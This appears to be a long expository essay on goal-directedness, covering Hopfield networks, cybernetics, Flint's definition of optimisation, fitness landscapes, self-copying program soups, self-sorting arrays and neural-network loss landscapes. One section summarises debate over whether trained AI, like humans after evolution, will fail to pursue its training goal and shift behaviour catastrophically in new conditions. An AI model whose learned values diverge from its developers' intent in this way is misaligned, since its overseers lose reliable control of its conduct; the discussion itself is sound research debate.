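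The existence of a function that falls as a system runs is weak evidence about the system, because an analyst can construct one for any system that has finitely many states and never returns to a state it has left. One example is the largest number of changes that could still follow. Hopfield's energy is more useful because an analyst can calculate it from the weights with a short formula, and so can identify the stopping points before running the network.

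### A ball, a thermostat and a planner

A Hopfield network reliably reaches certain states and corrects small errors on the way. Whether this counts as pursuing a goal depends on what else a goal requires. Three simpler systems help distinguish the possible requirements.

| System | What it responds to | What it can overcome | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | The slope beneath it | A push up the side | A ridge |
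| Heating with a thermostat | The gap between the measured temperature and the setting | An open window, if the heater is strong enough | A lamp next to the sensor |
| Route planner | The predicted length of several routes | A closed road that appears on its map | A serious error in the map |

The ball ends at the bottom, but nothing in it measures how far away the bottom is. The thermostat measures the gap between the temperature at its sensor and the set temperature, and switches the heater on or off to close it. This is its only response, so if a lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off even in a cold room. The planner compares courses of action before taking any of them, so it can choose a route that begins by leading away from the destination. A Hopfield network is like the ball because it can't make an uphill flip, even to reach a lower valley beyond.

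*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave an early account of purpose that places the boundary of purpose at the thermostat. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the account grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, meaning a definite relation between the object and some other object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards a final condition. A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works, as it is for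 a torpedo that seeks its target.

They emphasise *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour. The torpedo receives signals from its target and uses them to correct its course. A snake striking at a frog, by contrast, may receive no signal from it once the strike has begun. Some feedback also involves prediction, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be. Feedback does not guarantee success, because a machine that overcorrects will swing further and further to either side and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

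This account separates the ball from the thermostat, but it is harder to apply to the network. The units feed signals back to one another, yet no part of the network measures how far the current state is from the stored pattern. The 1943 method can't use this fact, because it deliberately leaves out internal structure. An outside observer can test a torpedo by moving its target and seeing whether the torpedo follows, but a stored pattern is not a separate object that the observer could move. Rosenblueth and colleagues also concede that "may be interpreted" makes their definition of purpose vague, though they think the concept too useful to abandon.

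### Small targets and wide basins

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes no demand for an error signal. Flint defines an *optimising system* by three features:

- It tends to move towards a small set of target configurations.
- It does so from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*.
- It continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way.

The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. A team of builders and their materials form an optimising system whose target is a finished house. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

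One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by descending the function (x² − 2)² in small steps. The program will still converge if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. But the function has a second minimum at −√2, so if someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program converges to about −1.414. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint takes it to be, since Flint includes every number the computer can represent. The program has this unrequested minimum for much the same reason as the four-unit network, because squaring discards the sign.

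A ball in a valley also counts, but only as a weak case. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, and other researchers have proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it carry the ball to the top instead, whereas changing where the ball settles on its own would require a different valley.

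By this definition the four-unit network is an optimising system, since all 16 of its states lead to one of two states. If only the stored pattern counts as the target, only five states always lead to it. The network is also easier to redirect than the ball, because the designer can store a pattern that differs in one unit by reversing the signs of that unit's three connections. The two-unit network that cycles forever is not an optimising system, because it keeps visiting all its states and so has no smaller set to move towards.

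### Objections to Flint's definition

In a review posted with Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that the definition merely restates what mathematicians call an attractor, a connection Flint acknowledges. The reviewer adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that remains in the basin will return anyway. The more substantial objection is that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that, without a learning requirement, runaway global warming counts as optimising for higher temperatures.

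Another commenter asked whether a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre would be optimising for a larger black hole. Flint agreed that it would, compared it to the ball rolling downhill, and accepted that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, an essay that surveys such difficulties, calls these cases "attractors as boring optimization". They satisfy most definitions of optimisation, but people usually care about optimisation because its results are surprising or impressive.

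Other objections concern the observer's choices. One commenter pointed out that an analyst can add any number of dummy variables that the system resets to zero at each step. This enlarges the basin but not the target set, so the system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimiser. Another commenter discussed a satellite in orbit, which Flint had excluded because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. Drag slowly brings a satellite down, so it does tend towards a different target, a heap of wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has rockets that hold it in orbit, they are a disturbance when the target is the wreckage, but part of the optimising system when the target is the orbit.

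These choices are a problem for any claim that a system has a goal, but some claims are still better than others. Once someone has fixed the variables, the target and the boundary of the system, whether the system recovers from a given disturbance is a matter of fact. For example, the four-unit network recovers its pattern after one unit is flipped, but may lose it after two are.

Another objection is that some goals have no target set. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster however fast they are already going. The commenter who gave this example proposed replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to increase. Flint replied that every system would then be an optimising system, since one can always find a ranking of states in which the system tends to move to higher-ranked ones. The commenter offered a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe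 as a counterexample. If someone moves the rock, nothing else happens, so only a ranking that treats all states as equal would fit. Flint accepted this and came to think that a definition could be based on rankings if it included a measure of the degree of optimisation that gave such a ranking a score of zero.

The same commenter preferred to define optimisation by what a system computes, such as whether it plans towards a goal, rather than by where it ends up. The route planner would qualify, but the ball and the Hopfield network would not. The commenter noted that this first attempt would also exclude evolution and would probably have to be broadened.

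## Natural selection and self-copying programs, where no objective is written down

Natural selection has no designer, unlike a Hopfield network, whose weights are chosen by a designer even though no part of the network computes its energy. Biologists still picture natural selection as a climb up a landscape whose height is fitness, so fitness can look like evolution's objective function.

### Fitness landscapes

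The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the *fitness landscape* in 1932. In one version, each point is a genotype, the set of gene variants an organism carries, and the point's height is the fitness of organisms with that genotype. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ by one mutation. With 20 genes that have two variants each, there are about a million genotypes, and each has 20 neighbours. A population is a cluster of points that shifts uphill as organisms with fitter genotypes leave more offspring.

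Wright's mathematical work used another version, in which each point describes a whole population. The coordinates are the frequencies of the gene variants, such as 30% for a variant that darkens fur, and the height is the average fitness of the population's members. The population's point moves a little each generation.

The number of peaks depends on how the genes interact. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model in the 1980s to vary how much they interact. A genotype has N genes, each in state 0 or 1, and its fitness is the sum of one contribution from each gene. A gene's contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other genes. Modellers usually draw the contributions at random, but a made-up example with two genes shows the effect of K.

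| Genotype | Fitness with K = 0 | Fitness with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 01 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 11 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

With K = 0, changing either gene from 0 to 1 always adds 2, so 11 is the only peak. With K = 1, 00 is also a peak, and a population there would have to pass through a genotype with a fitness of 3 to reach the higher peak. When K is at its maximum, N − 1, changing one gene changes every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. Each genotype then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being fitter than all its neighbours, which gives 2ᴺ/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 93 for ten genes. Hopfield's energy, with its sign reversed, is a special case of the model, because each unit's contribution depends on its own state and the states of the units it connects to.

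Wright thought that populations could cross valleys by chance. In a small population, a less fit variant sometimes spreads by luck, much as simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse state. It is unclear how often real populations need this luck, because long ridges of equal fitness may connect the peaks in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Fitness as a record of what reproduced

In novelty search, a program scored each network and used the scores to choose which networks would breed. Natural selection has no such scoring step. Suppose foxes in a snowy valley catch more brown hares than white ones because brown hares are easier to see, and as a result a white hare leaves four surviving young and a brown hare leaves two. A biologist can then record fitnesses of 4 and 2, but those numbers played no part in the selection.

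Many philosophers define fitness as an organism's propensity to leave offspring rather than the number it actually leaves. If fitness were the actual number, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition, and the survivor would count as fitter when lightning killed one of two identical twins. Nothing in nature needs to compute this propensity. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

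Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Suppose that each individual would have one offspring on its own. A cooperator gives up that offspring to produce a benefit worth three, which the whole population shares. If a share p of the population cooperates, everyone receives 3p, so a cooperator has fitness 3p and a defector has 3p + 1. The mean fitness is

p · 3p + (1 − p)(3p + 1) = 1 + 2p.

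The average number of offspring is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does. But a defector always has one more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors spread. If offspring behave like their parents and p is the current share of cooperators, the share in the next generation is 3p²/(1 + 2p).

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.54 |
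| 6 | 51% | 2.02 |
| 9 | 13% | 1.25 |
| 11 | 0.4% | 1.01 |

On Wright's landscape of populations, this population moves from near the highest point almost to the lowest.

If each type had a constant fitness, selection could not lower mean fitness, which would rise each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. For example, if half the population has a fitness of 2 and half has 1, the mean rises from 1.5 to 1.67. In the cooperator example, fitness depends on what the others do. A defector has a fitness of 3.7 when 90% cooperate but only 1 when nobody does, so each type's fitness falls as defectors spread.

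One quantity, the share of defectors, still rises throughout, but this only restates that defectors spread. In other cases there may be no such quantity. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and they can displace bacteria that make neither. Bacteria that make only the antidote can then displace the producers, because they don't use energy making the toxin. Once the toxin is gone, bacteria that make neither can displace those that make only the antidote. If the population returns to its original mixture, no function of the mixture can have risen at every step, just as no function could fall at every step of the two-unit network that cycled forever.

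### Hunger, sex and contraception

Selection has nevertheless produced animals that pursue goals. Suppose that some of our ancestors liked sweet food more than others did. Ripe fruit is sweet and nourishing, so those with the stronger preference ate better, left more offspring and passed the preference on. None of them needed to think about offspring. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating, and each circuit can guide behaviour without representing fitness.

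Hunger therefore fits the definition of an emergent goal. Nobody specified it, and a hungry person who finds one shop shut will look for another. In the ancestral environment, satisfying hunger and sexual desire usually helped people reproduce. Now people can eat sweets with little nourishment and use contraception to have sex without having children. The drives persist, but they no longer have the same effect on fitness, much as red doors stopped leading out of the maze in Mikulik's thought experiment.

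The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation executers" rather than fitness maximisers. An adaptation executer carries out the behaviours that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they still help. The description applies both to a dragonfly, whose brain is too small to represent fitness, and to a person who understands evolutionary theory but uses contraception.

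### The dispute over trained AI

Some AI safety researchers take this history as a warning. They usually refer to *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own offspring, with closer relatives counting for more. Their argument has three steps:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not try to maximise it, as their use of contraception shows.
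3. If developers optimise an AI for some goal, we should therefore not expect the AI to try to maximise that goal.

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, notes that apes, who could not reason about fitness, ate because they were hungry. Their human descendants became able to reason about fitness but still invented condoms. Soares fears that an AI's good behaviour will likewise fail to carry over when its abilities suddenly extend to new situations, an event he calls a "sharp left turn". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, uses the same history to argue that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that represents the function and keeps pursuing it in new conditions.

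Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes the first two steps. Against the first, he argues that selection acts on particular traits and may favour opposite traits at different times. He contrasts this with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose training always rewarded winning, whatever tactics that required. The bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing. Against the second, he argues that people still do most of what their ancestors did and that most still want children. He recognises that birth rates have fallen below replacement in many populations but gives this less weight because the fall is recent and may not last.

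The same view can apply to reward in reinforcement learning. In a simple training rule, the reward scales each adjustment to the policy, so it determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. On this view, the agent's past actions are a better guide to what it has learned than the reward function.

One respondent to Sotala agrees that "fitness is the objective" is loose shorthand but argues that this doesn't help his case. Selection favours long fur in animals living somewhere cold, then short fur once they move somewhere warm. One could equally say that selection favoured "long fur in the cold, short fur in the warm" all along, and a long enough list of such conditions would amount to fitness. Evolution had no separate way to select for fitness itself. Developers are in the same position, because rewarding one outcome also rewards everything that coincides with it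 during training. The system may learn whichever of these is simplest.

In response, Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. The weak version is only that behaviour may shift by some unknown amount when conditions change, and he accepts it. The strong version is that, judging by evolution, an AI's behaviour will by default shift catastrophically. He thinks the strong version overlooks an advantage AI developers have over natural selection, which is that they can train a system for one explicit goal from the beginning, while selection started with animals that could not represent fitness.

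Another commenter thinks the weak version is enough to cause alarm, because some drives specify very little about behaviour. The drive to breathe is practically the same as the behaviour, but people have to work out how to satisfy curiosity and altruism, and the answer can change abruptly. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people with the same drives eradicated smallpox. An AI that pursued an abstract goal by reasoning could change its actions just as suddenly. Sotala answers that our distant ancestors would have understood the wish to destroy a disease even if the methods baffled them, so the actions changed far more than the values did.

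Both of them can be right about smallpox, but the example is little reassurance about AI. People kept their old values and used them to do something new, which was welcome because the values were good. If an AI had learned slightly wrong values, keeping them would be the problem.

Humans are enough to support the weak version, which needs only one clear example. The strong version requires an estimate of how far behaviour usually shifts, and one species is a poor basis for that. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), the LessWrong user tailcalled points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, so what it appears to select for depends on how much weight each kind of organism gets. A critic in the comments asks why this matters to an argument about humans. It matters to the strong version because an estimate based only on humans leaves out nearly all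 of life.

### Programs that run and overwrite each other

Experimenters cannot rerun the history of life, so some have studied populations of computer programs. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray started his system Tierra with a self-copying program he had written by hand. The program's descendants diversified and included parasites, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). John Koza instead found self-copying programs by random search.

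In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random programs and no fitness function. They used a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Each program is a string of 64 bytes, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The instructions move two pointers along the string, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section in a loop. A typical experiment has 131,072 programs, which the researchers call a "primordial soup".

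1. Fill every program with random bytes.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them into a string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string as a single program, which may overwrite any part of itself, and stop it after at most 8,192 steps.
4. Cut the string in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Repeat with other pairs. In most experiments, also change a small share of bytes at random.

At first the programs mostly make meaningless changes to each other. But if one of them happens to contain a loop that copies its own half of the string onto the other half, two copies go back into the soup, and both can then copy themselves onto other programs. One such program copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

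Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers partly by how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. In 40% of 1,000 runs, copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. The time to takeover varied widely, and a few runs changed almost immediately. An established copier typically takes over at least half the soup in a number of epochs roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of programs. For example, repeated doubling would turn one copy into 131,072 in 17 steps. On a grid where programs meet only their neighbours, the takeover spreads as a wave and takes longer.

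Copiers could have been present from the start, or random changes could have produced them. The researchers therefore compared several kinds of run.

| Kind of run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | 40% |
| No random changes | 16,000 | About 40% |
| No random changes, and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Standard, but short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one hand-written copier added | 128 | 22% |

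Copiers took over in three of the 1,000 short runs. If 22% of single copiers take over within 128 epochs, then probably only about 14 of those soups contained a copier at or near the start. Most of the copiers in the long runs must have arisen later, and they arose just as often without random changes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers come mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

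The programming language also matters. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of the language they could write one of 25 bytes. When the researchers added a copier to the soup, it often took over, but none arose from random programs in SUBLEQ or its variant, even after billions of executions.

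A follow-up from the same Google team weakened the conclusion about where copiers come from. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests programs directly instead of waiting for a takeover. It runs a program next to random bytes, then repeats this with the copy until it has a chain of five. Using a slightly different version of the language, they measured the average number of programs they tested before finding a copier.

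| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs that run and overwrite each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies found in a soup shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can start the two pointers at matching positions in the two programs. Knierim and colleagues describe this last method as about 25 times as efficient as the soup, but their count of programs gives a factor of about 53. The lower figure matches a comparison with the number of interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.

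Random sampling is better than the soup at finding copiers only with suitable byte frequencies, which researchers can measure in a soup or choose from their knowledge of the language. When the researchers instead changed one byte in 200 of existing programs at each step, they needed 1.9 million tests with the best frequencies and 950 million with all values equally likely. Interaction is therefore a reasonable way to find copiers but not an unusually powerful one. Only interaction lets copiers take over, however, because a program that never overwrites another cannot spread. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined too many previously copied pieces, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

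No objective function determines which programs survive in any of these soups. The researchers measured how well the soup compressed, but unlike a novelty score, this number had no effect on what happened next. The soup still has something like an attractor, since many random starting points lead to a soup full of copies. An individual copier is a very simple adaptation executer, because its loop runs in much the same way whatever is on the other half of the string. In a run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced in detail, the first copier appeared around epoch 2,355 but could not handle zeros in the strings. It did not adjust to them, and after zeros had spread through the soup, a different family of copiers took over.

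### Arrays that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) argue that simple, familiar sorting algorithms show goal-directed behaviour that nobody programmed. They count something as a goal if a system can, to some degree, still reach it despite obstacles.

A normal sorting program controls a whole list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule, and they used three rules based on standard algorithms:

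- Under *bubble sort*, a cell swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- Under *insertion sort*, a cell swaps with a larger left-hand neighbour once everything to its left is in order.
- Under *selection sort*, a cell tries to take the leftmost position. If the cell there has a smaller number, it tries the next position to the right.

All three rules sorted 100 cells. The arrays also handled "frozen" cells better than ordinary sorting programs, where a frozen cell is one that could not start a swap. With one frozen cell that others could still move, bubble sort finished with no errors on average. Such an array is an optimising system by Flint's definition, and its target is the sorted order. Although no cell checks whether the whole array is in order, this target is not an emergent goal, because the designers chose the rules to reach it.

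The first behaviour Zhang and colleagues describe as unprogrammed is "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal to reach it later. They measured progress by *sortedness*, the share of cells that are larger than their left-hand neighbour. Sortedness sometimes fell before rising further. In bubble sort, their score for this pattern rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. The rise was smaller in insertion sort, and selection sort showed no clear trend. They see the rise as evidence that the backtracking is a response to obstacles, not random.

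Whether the array ever moves away from its goal depends on the measure, however. Consider bubble sort on four numbers:

| Array | Sortedness (the first cell always counts) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap lowers sortedness, but it also puts 4 and 1 in the right order. Under bubble sort and insertion sort, every swap corrects one neighbouring pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged, so the number of pairs in the wrong order falls by exactly one. This holds even when frozen cells block some swaps. A random array of 100 numbers has 2,475 pairs in the wrong order on average, and Zhang and colleagues counted averages of 2,449 swaps for bubble sort and 2,483 for insertion sort. By this measure, the arrays move steadily toward sorted order, as a Hopfield network moves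 toward lower energy, and never move away from it to get around an obstacle.

The second unprogrammed behaviour is clustering. Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed one rule with cells that followed another, and recorded the share of cells whose left-hand neighbour followed the same rule. The share began at 0.5, rose during sorting, and returned to 0.5 at the end. As a control, they gave the cells two labels but had them all follow the same rule.

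| Mixture | Highest value with one rule | Highest value with two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The effect is real but smaller than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. Zhang and colleagues write that the cells act as though they had an affinity for their own kind, although no rule refers to kinds. They also offer a simpler explanation, that selection cells may reach their places early and sit together until the slower cells catch up, since an array that uses only selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps, fewer than half as many as the others. The gap over the control is smallest for bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast.

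In the short forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objects that once each number acts on its own, the experiment studies a group of simple agents rather than the original algorithm. Researchers have known for decades that such groups form unexpected patterns. This is a fair objection to the claim of novelty, but a pattern could still be a goal even if it isn't new.

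A better test is whether the array restores the clusters after a disturbance. With 100 different numbers, sorting breaks up the clusters, so the array does not settle into a clustered state. Zhang and colleagues then used only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten cells for each, so that clusters could survive in a sorted array. In the two mixtures that included selection sort, the final clustering values were 0.65 and 0.7. They suggest that the array may be aiming for a particular degree of clustering. But the finished array would not restore a cluster that was broken up by exchanging two cells with the same number and different rules. The numbers would still be in order, and cells never swap with an equal, so the two cells would not change back.

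## Training a neural network on a landscape of weights

Engineers who train a neural network write an objective function, called the loss, and the training program uses it at every step. No such function determines which bacteria or self-copying programs survive. But the loss scores settings of the network's weights, and the finished network normally works without it. Even training that fully minimizes the loss can therefore leave open what the network will do in a new situation.

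### One step of training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, give the loss in its usual form:

L(θ) = (1/m) · [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₘ, yₘ; θ)].

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, and m is the number of training examples. Each example consists of an input x, such as a picture, and its correct label y. The function ℓ measures how badly a network with weights θ predicts that label.

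A model small enough to follow by hand has two weights and sorts toys into balls and blocks. It computes w₁·shape + w₂·colour, and its output should be +1 for a ball and −1 for a block. Shape is +1 for round and −1 for square, and colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue. In the training set, every ball is red and every block is blue. The output is therefore w₁ + w₂ for a ball and −(w₁ + w₂) for a block. If ℓ is the squared error, every toy contributes the same amount, and the loss is

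L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The standard training method is *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch, a random sample of the training examples.
2. Run the network on the batch and compute the average loss.
3. Compute the gradient, here the slope of the loss along each weight.
4. Multiply the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weights.

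Suppose training starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. The model outputs 0 for every toy, so the loss is 1. The gradient for each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) = −2, so both weights rise by 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.36. The next step takes the weights to (0.32, 0.32) and the loss to 0.13. Further steps move the weights toward (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.

Every toy here gives the same gradient, so the choice of batch makes no difference. In realistic data the gradient varies from batch to batch, and a step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the whole training set. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare this variation, or noise, with a temperature, like the one that lets simulated annealing accept a worse state. The comparison is loose, because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes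 as the weights move.

### Weights and states of the world

The host who counts quarrels between dinner guests also minimises a written function, but one that ranges over states of the world.

| | Training loss | Count of quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| What is a point? | A setting of all the weights, and so a whole network | A seating plan |
| What are its neighbours? | Networks with slightly different weights | Plans that differ by one swap |
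| What evaluates the function? | The training program | The host |
| Does evaluation continue in use? | No, it ends with training | Yes, for as long as the host keeps rearranging |
| What else affects the value? | The training examples | Which guests dislike each other |

Both functions depend on facts outside the point they score, but a change in those facts affects each differently. If two guests fall out during dinner, the host's next count includes the new quarrel, and the host can reseat them. A model may get blue balls wrong if the toymaker starts selling them after training has ended, but nothing computes the new loss, so the weights don't change. Some developers keep training a network while people use it, which keeps the loss in use.

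Huang and Deng's review treats the loss as an energy and the weights as the particles of a physical system. According to the review, however, the loss is not strictly a physical energy, because it depends on the data and usually changes when the training procedure does.

### A line of minima

The toy model's loss is zero wherever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The landscape is a straight valley, and every point on its floor is a global minimum. The models along the floor all give the same output for each toy in the training set, but their outputs for a blue ball differ because that output is w₁ − w₂.

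| Weights | Loss | Output for a red ball | Output for a blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 (ball) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 (block) |

Descent from (0, 0) reaches the undecided model, descent from (0.6, −0.4) reaches (1, 0), and descent from (−0.4, 0.6) reaches (0, 1). Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Training therefore never changes the model's output for a blue ball.

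Now suppose an engineer records colour on a scale twice as large, with +2 for red and −2 for blue. The loss becomes (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², and the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so descent from (0, 0) now ends at (0.2, 0.4). For a red ball, shape contributes 0.2 to the output and colour contributes 0.8. For a blue ball, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model classifies it as a block.

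The loss does not favour colour, since a model that uses shape alone, at (1, 0), also has a loss of zero. The trained model relies more on colour because descent started at (0, 0) and changed the colour weight faster, as colour was recorded in larger numbers. The engineer could have removed this bias by recording colour differently, without changing the error formula.

New examples change the landscape itself. Return colour to its original scale and let a share p of the toys break the pattern, as blue balls or red blocks. The loss is then

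(1 − p)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + p(w₁ − w₂ − 1)².

For any p between 0 and 1, the only minimum is (1, 0). If half the toys break the pattern, the loss is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², a round bowl. If only 1% do, the valley remains, but its floor slopes gently towards (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1 and the full training set at every step, a model at (0.5, 0.5) needs 173 steps to raise its output for a blue ball from 0 to 0.5, while an error in w₁ + w₂ halves in fewer than two steps. A few exceptions can therefore determine which model is best, even though training takes many steps to approach it.

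### Plots of the landscape and what they leave out

A large network may have billions of weights, which gives its landscape billions of dimensions. A point with no slope is a local minimum only if the landscape rises in every direction from it. If the landscape falls in some directions, the point is a *saddle point*, and descent can continue from there. If the landscape were equally likely to curve up or down in each of 20 directions, independently of the others, only about one in a million points with no slope would be a local minimum.

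Real curvatures are not independent coin tosses, but early theoretical work based on disordered magnets reached a similar conclusion, that poor local minima become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows. Huang and Deng note that the assumptions of this work remain unverified for practical networks. They also report more direct evidence from measurements on trained networks, where the landscape curves strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most. The toy model's valley has one direction of each kind.

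Li and colleagues drew the surroundings of trained networks. Their method chooses two random directions δ and η from the trained weights θ* and plots

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).

The height of the plot at (α, β) is the loss of the network that lies α steps along one direction and β along the other.

How wide a valley appears depends partly on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting the network's outputs. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 then leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But a change of fixed size disturbs small weights far more than large ones, so one of two equivalent networks can appear to lie in a wide valley and the other in a narrow one.

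*Filter normalisation* corrects for this. A filter is the group of weights that produces one feature in a layer. The method rescales each filter in the random direction to the length of the corresponding filter in the trained network. If the network's filter has length 5 and the random one has length 2, the method multiplies the random one by 2.5.

Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. In plots without filter normalisation, the small-batch network appeared to lie in the wider valley. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the large-batch network appeared to lie in the wider one, although the small-batch network made fewer errors on new images with or without weight decay. After filter normalisation, networks in wider valleys made fewer errors on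 new images.

The best-known plots by Li and colleagues compare two versions of ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers. One version has skip connections, which carry the input of a group of layers around them and add it to their output. Its surface looks like a smooth bowl, while the version without them has a jagged surface, with large regions where the downhill direction does not point towards the minimum. Removing the skip connections made little difference in 20-layer networks, but Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer network without them. The photographs and the formula for the error were the same throughout, so removing the connections could make the landscape harder without changing the goal the designers had specified.

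A two-dimensional plot leaves out nearly every direction. If it contains a ridge, the full landscape has one too. A bowl shape is weaker evidence, because each curvature in the plot is a weighted average of curvatures in the full landscape, and many upward curves can outweigh a few downward ones. Li and colleagues checked for this by computing the full landscape's most negative and most positive curvatures at points across their plots. For DenseNet, another network with skip connections, the negative curvatures were less than 1% the size of the positive ones over a large region.

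Random slices also miss flat directions. In the toy landscape, a slice through (0.5, 0.5) shows a single minimum in every direction except exactly along the valley floor. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained networks, random directions captured almost none of the networks' movement, while two well-chosen directions captured 40% to 90% of it.

### Paths between separately trained networks

Researchers long pictured each trained network at the bottom of its own valley, and straight-line slices through the landscape supported this picture. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) measured the error along a straight line between the weights of two trained image classifiers. The error reached 90% at the halfway point, no better than guessing among ten categories.

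They then looked for a detour with a single bend. Their program repeatedly picked a random point on the bent path, computed the loss there and adjusted the bend to reduce that loss. The resulting paths had nearly constant loss. The two networks looked isolated in one two-dimensional slice of the landscape but connected in another.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between two networks, moved the points downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more points where the loss was still high. They concluded that trained networks are best seen as points in one connected region of low loss. The networks at the ends were distinct, since each misclassified at most 70% of the images that the other got wrong.

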